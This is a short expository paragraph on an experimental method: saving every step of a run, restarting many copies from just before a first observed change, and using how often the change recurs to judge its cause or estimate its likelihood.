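An experimenter who saves every step can apply the resolution test and find the first change that unmodified copies do not show. The experimenter can then restart many copies from just before that step. If nearly all of them make the same change, its cause was probably already present in the saved state. If only a few do, the experimenter can use their frequency to estimate the chance of such a change, which is not possible from a single run.
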